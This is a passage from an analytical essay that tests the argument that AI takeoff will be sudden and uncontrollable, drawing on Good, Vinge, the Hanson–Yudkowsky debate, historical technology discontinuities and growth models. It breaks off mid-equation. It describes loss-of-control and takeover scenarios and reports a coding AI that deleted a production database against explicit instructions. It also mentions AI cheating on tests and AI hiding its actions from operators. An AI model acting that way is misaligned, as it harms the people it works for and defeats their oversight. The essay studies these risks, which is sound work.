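# The "old rules no longer apply" argument for sudden AI takeoff: capability growth and loss of control

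## The claim, and the difference between a more capable system and an uncontrolled one

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence, most likely AI, takes over the work of technical progress. Many writers expect change after that point to be so fast that people living before it can say little about what follows. Some go further and argue that once AI exceeds human ability, past patterns and assumed limits will stop holding, so we should expect takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, to be both sudden and uncontrollable. This old-rules argument combines two predictions that a reader can accept or doubt separately: that AI systems will become vastly more capable, and that they will escape the constraints on them.

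### Good's condition and Vinge's runaway

The British statistician I. J. Good made the first prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and he was hopeful about it, writing that human survival depends on building one early. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The time that one round takes is the generation time.

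Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in full in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper). He was sure of the explosion but left open whether the machine could be controlled. His condition is easily left out when he is quoted, as on organism.earth's page of his sayings, which ends the sentence at "need ever make".

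The second prediction came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, at a March 1993 symposium meant to stimulate thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years (NASA, 1993). In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

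Vinge argued for speed by analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, machines that ran such trials faster still would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. In the sentence behind the old-rules argument, he wrote that for people the change would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules", possibly within moments, and a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He gave no argument there that broken rules lead to loss of control, though he later argued that confining such a machine is impractical. He also quoted Good's condition and dismissed it, saying that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

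In the 1993 text, Vinge left open which rules he meant. In *Technological Singularity*, the slightly changed version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, Vinge (1993) wrote that the change would throw away "all the human rules", which sounds more like law and custom. His later explanations focused instead on what people can predict. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost". Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared our grasp of the events beyond it to a flatworm's grasp of opera. Press accounts took up this version. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, the singularity is a boundary "beyond which the old rules no longer applied", and the reason given is that nobody on this side could know what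 lies on the other.

The word "singularity" also causes trouble because, in mathematical models, singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date, as 1/(T − t) does when the time t reaches T. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. For example, e raised to the power t² eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, said that nothing need become infinite at his singularity.

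### The argument in five steps

Spread out, the old-rules argument runs like this:

1. AI speeds up AI progress, through recursive self-improvement.
2. Past trends stop predicting what comes next.
3. Assumed limits on what AI systems can do, or on how fast they can improve, fail.
4. People lose control of the systems.
5. All this happens suddenly, in minutes to weeks.

The argument uses "rules" in three senses. In the step about trends, a rule is a regularity, like the steady curve of hardware improvement from which Vinge drew his dates. The end of a regularity only makes the forecasts based on it wrong. In the step about limits, a rule is a limit people believed in, such as that no machine can do a certain task, or that none will be able to for at least ten years. In the step about control, a rule is an order or a restriction, and what matters is whether the system obeys it or something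 enforces it. The failure of forecasts about AI therefore doesn't imply that shutdown procedures will fail too.

No step entails the next, either. For example, AI may speed up AI progress without breaking the old trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the help from AI only makes up the difference. Some people who believe in a singularity expect trends to continue. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky divided discussion of the subject into three schools, which a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum matches to people: accelerating change to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the event horizon to Vinge, and the intelligence explosion to Good. In its strong form, the accelerating-change school holds that technology feeds on itself but still follows smooth, typically exponential curves that people can use to make forecasts.

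Trends can also break downwards. Vinge warned his 2005 audience of programmers against trusting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and in two of his four scenarios exponential hardware growth levelled off or collapsed. A broken trend weakens the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases rather than from the details of the present one. But it does not necessarily mean that a limit on progress has disappeared. A laboratory that doubles its usual rate of progress may still be limited by its supply of chips.

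Even if an AI system exceeds an expected limit and proves a theorem that experts had thought was decades away, its operator can still close the program.

Loss of control can be slow. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting it from public information, describes how it can build up through drift and dependency, with no single event to mark it. The paper contrasts this with an older literature in which a system either remains under human control or does not. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, call loss of control a "creeping problem" because the moment when control was lost may be hard to identify.

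Vinge did not think a sudden takeoff was certain. He distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take under 100 hours and have no obvious precursors, from a soft one lasting years. In a 2008 interview, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought the hundred-hour version very unlikely, while he, reasoning by analogy, found it less implausible than they did. Takeoff speed does affect control. Vinge saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, but he compared the onset of a hard one to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning. Even so, a slow takeoff only gives people time to act, and they may not use it.

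Gaps between the steps do not refute an argument of this sort, because each step could still be likely given the ones before it. But the probabilities multiply, so someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole sequence about 33 per cent (0.8^5). These numbers are only an illustration, and 33 per cent would not be the chance of losing control of AI, because people could also lose control slowly or with no takeoff at all.

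### Capability, access and control

Capability is what a system can do when it has the tools, information and permission a task needs. Access is the range of actions it can carry out with the tools, permissions and connections it actually has. A model may be capable of running a company's payroll but have access only to a chat window. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system. Some papers use "control" to mean what an AI can reach, which makes it easier to confuse a more capable system with an uncontrolled one.

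Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish intrinsic factors, which belong to the AI system, from extrinsic ones. The intrinsic factors include capabilities, the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities, the behaviours it tends to display in real use. For example, a system that can deceive its operators might rarely do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats how often and why AI systems use abilities that could undermine human control as a separate question.

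The extrinsic factors lie in the system's surroundings. Deployment context is what a system is used for and the environment it is used in. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army carries very different risks from one that works in the same army's targeting system. Affordances are the system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as an email server or an internet connection. Permissions are what the system is authorised to do. A system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts there without permission to publish any, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site.

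Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to work on the extrinsic factors because these are easier to act on now. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous, but an employer can already decide whether an AI system gets an email account. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this approach will only work for a limited time. More capable systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or get around restrictions in ways nobody foresaw, and the people deploying them will have their own reasons to loosen restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that competition can lead deployers to cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions when these are costly or slow to develop. Capability and access are distinct, but greater capability can lead to greater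 access, and disagreement about how strong this effect is accounts for much of the disagreement over the old-rules argument.

### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. It comes in degrees, and official definitions differ on how severe it must be. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which Stix and colleagues quote, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read broadly, this would include an AI that cheats on a test its user has set. The 2026 safety report's definition, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives it, would exclude such cheating because it requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

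The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy document, gives another of the definitions in the Apollo collection. It describes an AI that becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Because this definition includes capability as the cause, anyone who adopts it assumes the link between capability and loss of control that the old-rules argument has to establish.

People can lose control of AI without having it taken by force. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes two routes, both drawn from an earlier safety report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors delegate too, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems get round or oppose human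 oversight. The runaway Vinge describes could take either route, although his comparison with rabbits suggests something closer to indifference to humans.

To sort the possible outcomes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They propose three grades:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The upper boundary is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a US assessment of national risks. In one of their examples, a coding AI wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
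- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

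Stix and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for the bounded and strict grades, but they think some deviations may still be early warnings. The database case shows why a deviation might be one, since the AI had the means to delete the data and the only safeguard was an instruction not to.

The scale is meant to measure both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but the team used a single estimate of economic cost for both axes of the chart. It therefore measures damage better than loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that people could lose control irrecoverably without extinction or catastrophe, for instance by ending up on the margins of a world that AI systems run. That outcome fits Vinge's "beyond any hope of control" but is hard to place on a scale of economic cost.

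### Five kinds of constraint

A constraint is anything that limits what a system can do or how fast it can improve. The phrase "all the previous rules" lumps together at least five kinds:

- Natural laws and proved theorems. No signal travels faster than light. Logic binds the people giving orders as well: no system can carry out the instruction "Disobey me", an example in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.
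- Material resources. Training a large model takes chips and electricity, and a brilliant design for the next model supplies neither.
- Minimum durations. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops by their delays. Improving software has the shortest, since it requires only the training of new models. Expanding chip production has the longest, since somebody has to build factories. These delays put a floor under the generation time.
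- Presumed limits, such as unproved conjectures and trend lines. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for a large family of scheduling and routing problems, but nobody has proved it.
- Arrangements made by people. An employer lets an AI agent read the company's accounts and requires a human signature on every payment.

Presumed limits, physical constraints and arrangements made by people fail for different reasons, if they fail at all. A presumed limit may never have been real, and a more capable system might discover this. Physical constraints, such as the need for electricity, are real, but a more capable system might loosen them without removing them, by finding a design that needs less power or a method that skips a slow stage. Arrangements made by people can fail with a weak system as easily as with a capable one, for example if the person who should sign the payments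 stops reading them.

### Four combinations

Separating capability from control leaves four cases:

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Large capability gain | A far more capable system works within narrow access, and people can still correct or stop it | A far more capable system acts beyond anyone's ability to direct or stop it |
| No large capability gain | Progress levels off, and people supervise the systems they have | People give an existing system too much access, or depend on it until they cannot step in |

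Evidence that an AI system has become more capable is not enough to tell whether it is out of control. That requires evidence about what the system can access, how it tends to behave, and the people in charge of it.

Good's docile machine belongs in the cell where capability rises sharply and people keep control. So does a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, which Vinge reports and rejects, to confine superhuman machines physically or by rules so that people could examine their results and use them safely. People disagree about whether such confinement would last. But a sharp rise in capability is logically compatible with continued human control, because a system can improve enormously at mathematics while its access stays the same.

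In Vinge's singularity, AI becomes more capable and people lose control of it. Even here, greater capability alone does not cause the loss of control. The system also has to acquire access, or people have to give it access, and it has to act against their wishes or beyond their understanding.

Vinge also described a case with no great gain in capability and no loss of control. In one of his 2005 scenarios, "Legacy Software Forever", hardware stops improving, and programmers spend their time searching through old code or rewriting what already exists.

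People can lose control of AI even when it has hardly improved, and this is the case they most often overlook. An operator could connect an existing model to a power grid with permission to act alone, and an ordinary malfunction might then cause the loss of control that proponents of the old-rules argument expect from a superintelligence. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people could also cause a loss of control deliberately, by releasing highly agentic systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly than the ability to direct, correct or stop a system. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a town whose food deliveries collapse because of a faulty AI scheduler has lost some control even if its engineers can switch the scheduler off. Under this definition, losses of control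 are much more common, and they can happen through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. The paper concludes that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time.

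## Evidence from history: when past patterns stop holding

The old-rules argument holds only if past trends stop predicting what comes next. Trends have broken before, and the economist Robin Hanson used the record of those breaks to forecast another in a June 2008 blog post, "Outside View of Singularity". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes and answers the post in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. They argued about the subject for five years, in blog posts, a live debate and that paper.

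### Hanson's four jumps

Hanson saw long stretches of steady growth interrupted, rarely and with little warning, by jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a magazine article excerpted in the blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), he wrote that each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before.

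Those ratios give a rough forecast. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years. It would double every three months if it grew 60 times as fast, and every three weeks if it grew 250 times as fast. Hanson himself forecast somewhat faster growth, with the economy doubling every week to every month after a transition of a few years at most. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. He thought the next jump was perhaps overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century.

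The timing assumes that each era multiplies the economy by a comparable amount before a faster one takes over. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list message about the same growth eras, states this assumption explicitly. It also describes the change from hunting to farming as sharp and the change from farming to industry as smoother. Farming largely replaced hunting, whereas industry worked alongside farming.

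Hanson expected people to resist his forecast by saying that the next jump would be an exception. "Remember how all the old rules didn't apply to the new dotcom economy?" he asked. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many investors argued that the usual ways of valuing a company were out of date, and then internet shares collapsed. Hanson worried that people who reason from the details of a case forget how quickly errors in those details accumulate.

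The dotcom boom is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims an exception to past patterns, but some of those claims are right. At each of Hanson's jumps, an old growth rate stopped applying, and anyone who predicted this on the eve of industrialisation would have been correct. Hanson expected the fifteen-year doubling time to end too. He expected the pattern in the jumps to last, but he had only four of them, spread over 600 million years. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts dismissed the forecast as numerology, because nothing in physics requires the pattern to continue and the earlier changes had so little in common.

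### When the cause of a trend changes

The best support for the outside view comes from small, repeated tasks. Yudkowsky's *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which some people planned their Christmas shopping in detail, including where and when they would do it. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others only gave a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They said they had also finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. The students would have made a better forecast by relying on their own record instead of their plans.

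Yudkowsky accepted this result for essays and shopping. A student brings the same habits to the next essay as to the last one, but Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would change the process that produces the trend.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every eighteen months. He once asked Kurzweil about a graph on which this trend continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, to the point where it matched a billion of them. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as basic and the engineers as secondary. Engineers make the improvements, he argued, so faster engineers should make them faster. Minds a million times as fast as ours could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it hard to believe that they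 would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. He also mentioned a simple calculation in which faster researchers shorten each doubling, though he did not trust it as a numerical forecast.

Yudkowsky compared his objection to the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that inflation was high when unemployment was low, and the reverse, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. A government might conclude that it could reduce unemployment by accepting a bit more inflation. But in Yudkowsky's account, economists had observed the curve while the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Fed stopped trying, in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect more inflation, and the curve shifted.

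A common textbook version of the curve shows how:

inflation = expected inflation − b × (unemployment − normal unemployment)

The number b measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. Suppose b is 1, people expect 2 per cent inflation, and the government holds unemployment one percentage point below normal. Inflation is then 3 per cent. Once people expect 3 per cent and build it into wages and prices, the same level of unemployment brings 4 per cent. The old curve was accurate while expectations stayed the same, but the policy based on it raised them.

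Lucas's wider lesson was that forecasters should look for the deeper causes that a change of policy leaves alone, usually listed as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources. AI would change the technology, so Yudkowsky had good reason to doubt that a curve drawn from human engineering would still hold. But the Lucas critique depends on some things staying fixed, so it doesn't imply that every regularity fails at once. A forecaster who believed that preferences, technology and resources had all stopped mattering would have nothing left to build a model with.

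The critique also doesn't establish which way a pattern will break. An economist needed a theory of how people form expectations to know that the Phillips curve would shift against the government. Yudkowsky likewise needed a theory of how hard it is to improve chips, and he admitted that nobody had measured this well. He suggested that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to keep pace with what the industry expected from Moore's Law. In that case, the difficulty of improving chips might have varied much more than the smooth curve suggests.

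### Choosing what to compare AI with

To take an outside view, people have to decide which past cases count as similar. Forecasters call this set of cases the reference class. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which everyone argues from a different class. Hanson compared self-improving AI to farming and industry. A writer on the forum LessWrong compared belief in the singularity to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and put the success rate of those beliefs at zero. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design. Each choice gives a different forecast, and whatever happens, somebody can claim afterward that their class was the right one.

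Yudkowsky suspected that people often choose the reference class to fit a conclusion they have already reached. He also thought the dotcom remark shut down discussion by implying that further argument about the details was a sign of vanity. Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on those details and had never claimed that one projection settled the matter.

Their deeper disagreement was over what makes two events alike. Yudkowsky, in *The First World Takeover*, a post from the 2008 debate, described the first self-copying molecule as a break with everything before it, because it began natural selection, the first process in the world that searched for better designs. An observer who knew only the lifeless universe would have thought a squirrel absurd. In other posts he argued that innovations since then had almost always left the main process producing new designs unchanged. He allowed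 a few small exceptions, such as sex, which altered how natural selection itself worked, and he thought everything went faster after them. Natural selection produced brains, and people used them to invent farming and science, but science did not rewire the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own program, he argued, would be improving its own ability to make further improvements.

Hanson tried to test this idea against history. He reasoned that if changes to the designer matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with things like sex, writing and science. He found little sign of this. Humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar factors. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

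Yudkowsky answered that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20 per cent better and need 10 per cent more food. It would replace the old kind, but the land would support fewer wolves, so counting wolves would miss the improvement. This is a fair point about measurement, but Hanson asked why, if such changes had not produced the speed-ups of the past, anyone should expect one to produce a speed-up in the future.

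In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that new ideas should be tested on familiar cases first. He wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent theories, and that the distant future is the worst place to try one out because nobody can check the result. Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have helped someone foresee human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

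Hanson later gave a milder version of his case in *Foom Debate, Again*. ("Foom" is the debaters' word for a very fast, local takeoff.) He called the past jumps a useful but weak starting point, and said that the categories should come from economists' research on growth. He wrote that many dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but overall growth has suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and most new factors have not had that effect. In *Vet Abstractions*, he said his main criticism of AI risk discussions was that they fail to test ideas against examples.

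Three jumps among dozens of factors suggest a low starting probability that any new factor will produce one, but they can't show how much a direct argument about this particular factor should raise that probability. Hanson's rule is a good defense against theories that merely sound plausible, but it is weakest when something is really new, and the two men disagreed about whether self-improving AI is new in the relevant way.

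### Sudden jumps in 38 technology trends

One way to get beyond four cases is to look at smaller ones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched the history of technology for abrupt progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in substance in 2020) explains that the team gathered candidates from its own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then chose measures for which it could find data. The team ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

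The team measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years, so the advance came 95 years early. The team counted an advance as a discontinuity if it came more than ten years early, and as a large one if it came more than a hundred years early. It called a discontinuity robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

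It found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends. Fourteen of them were both large and robust, and these came from just ten events, which Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size, to about five times the weight of any earlier ship |
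| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message, which had taken over a week by ship |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same measure, after the first cable had failed within about a month |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object, to about 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed, to about four times that of the fastest liner |
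| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight, from about twice that of TNT to 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for current without resistance, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

The causes of these breaks vary. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars. The Paris Gun may reflect little more than a change in demand. Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anyone had thought it worth the loss of accuracy. As far as Grace could tell, the *Great Eastern* was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.

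Several jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were far faster than ships, so the record jumped. The same happened with missiles, and Grace points out that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957. An abrupt change in one measure may therefore be predictable from steady progress in another.

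Discontinuities also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed rate sharply at least once, and in fourteen of these a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

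The study proves that large jumps happen, but it doesn't measure how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that its researchers, who were looking for jumps, followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and that their sample was probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. About 32 per cent of the trends had a large, robust discontinuity. A comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities* explains that this is the share of already promising candidates that passed the last tests, so it doesn't measure how common jumps are in technology as a whole. The figure is at most a loose upper limit on that rate. Even in this sample, large and robust jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of the average trend's total progress.

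Most of the jumps also don't resemble the one in the old-rules argument. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Makers often care more about other things than these features. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power for their weight, but the team found no clear gain in destruction per dollar. A takeoff would need a jump in something much broader. The sample also included only two AI trends. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition was even ten years ahead of trend, although the image data went back only two years. None of the 38 technologies was doing the research that improved it, which is the feature Yudkowsky thought would make the difference.

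### Gradual technology and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about thresholds of this kind in AI itself. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and he took about 3 per cent as normal. This "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. World output has not yet doubled in four years, so his prediction remains open.

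Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that earlier systems had changed.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one, but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so without having a similar effect. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI methods, yet broke the trend in computer Go. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything. Yudkowsky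 also expected recursive self-improvement to turn a small technical lead into a large one. He expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year, with no boom before AI killed everyone.

The best historical evidence for Yudkowsky's view is the difference between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano's explanation was that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and usefulness rose sharply as a side effect. AI companies do try to make useful systems, he argued, so they should find and sell the intermediate improvements. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the one relevant case and then relying on an intuition that progress is smooth. He said evolution had shown that a small change to a brain can produce many new skills at once.

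The disagreement depends on how closely economic effects follow technical progress, which can be measured, so "I find neither inference decisive" would be the wrong way to put it.

The history of transatlantic travel shows that steady progress can have sudden effects, since years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes produced one abrupt jump in crossing speed. But airlines had no market for flights that ended halfway across the ocean, whereas AI companies can sell systems that do only part of a job. Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff is stronger where partial ability is useful, and Yudkowsky's argument for sudden takeoff is stronger where partial ability is worthless or where a system has reason to hide it.

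### How the 2008 predictions fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an assessment written about fifteen years after the debate began, scores the smaller predictions that the two men made along the way. For each one it asks whose view would have left a believer less surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky did better on two:

- He dismissed Cyc, a project to write out common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. Hanson had thought it promising.
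- He expected AI to arrive before emulations, which are detailed computer copies of human brains. Hanson thought emulations slightly more likely to come first.

Hanson did better on three:

- He expected AI designs to converge, so that one system could use what another had learned. Developers now routinely reuse parts of trained networks.
- He expected an improvement in one AI project to help others. A better version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, helps with speech and images too.
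- He gave more weight to computing power, and Yudkowsky more to clever algorithms. From 2012 to 2020 the computing power used in training doubled about every six months, and most of the notable advances depended on it.

Overall, Hanson probably did a little better, although a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for him. That counts in favour of his habit of relying on tested ideas. It doesn't test whether a fast takeoff will happen, since neither man expected one by a particular date. The evidence on computing power comes mostly from before 2020, so it is a weaker guide to what has driven progress since. The results on sharing mainly concern who would gain from a takeoff, because one project is less likely to leave all the others behind if improvements spread easily.

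### Which way a trend breaks

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 post that a system whose output feeds back into its own design could break from past patterns in either direction, progressing very fast or hardly at all. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, can be used on itself, but it might become 50 per cent faster once and then never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program, revised its own rules of thumb and then revised a few more before it stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought that a more capable system would take off, and that a middle course was unlikely, but he based this on his reading of evolution and human history rather than on the feedback loop alone.

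Technologies have also fallen below their past trends. The speed at which a single processor carries out instructions stopped following its old exponential curve in 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Ship sizes are an even closer parallel, because the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, not 400. Ships then stopped following the curve, and on many measures nobody built one larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

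Even when a trend breaks upward, other limits can remain. The first Atlantic cable carried short messages faster than ships could, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Physicists had taken the leading theory of superconductors to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The new ceramics passed that supposed limit within a year or so, but they still needed cooling to nearly -200°C.

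The same reasoning applies to AI that does AI research. It would change who does the work, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on the pace of human researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or stalls depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Anyone who expects AI to overcome limits with other causes has to argue for that separately. Yudkowsky made this point about vaccines in 2021, when he said that designing one in an hour instead of a day would achieve little because approval takes up most of the time. He expected that barrier to last until an AI could get around the officials. That is a claim about what the AI could do to people and institutions, and trends in the speed of research can't establish it.

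## Evidence from growth models: what a sudden takeoff requires

Economists have long used mathematical models to study how research produces growth even as the remaining problems get harder, and since about 2017 several have applied them to AI. These models are relevant to two steps of the old-rules argument, the claims that AI speeds up AI progress and that the takeoff happens suddenly.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats AI systems that get better and faster at research as a growing research workforce that builds its own successors. Such feedback loops are common in technology. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, since better AI may not help with the parts of research that limit progress, and more research may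 not yield better AI.

People also use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the phrase for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. It uses a weaker category, "self-sustaining acceleration", for AI that keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power supplied from outside.

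### The standard equation

Many of the models come down to one equation, which Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point. Let A be some measure of AI capability. Then

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much faster A rises as it gets larger. When A doubles, its rate of increase is multiplied by 2^r, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

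Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Level after 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | About 6 times the start |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | About 11 times the start |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | Infinite |

When r is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, here just under 41 months. In this equation, any r above 1 produces this singular growth found in the mathematical models.

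Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The modellers claim that such a curve might fit much of the rise better than an exponential would, until a factor the equation leaves out becomes dominant.

### Where r comes from

The usual route to r starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

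Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The two exponents matter most:

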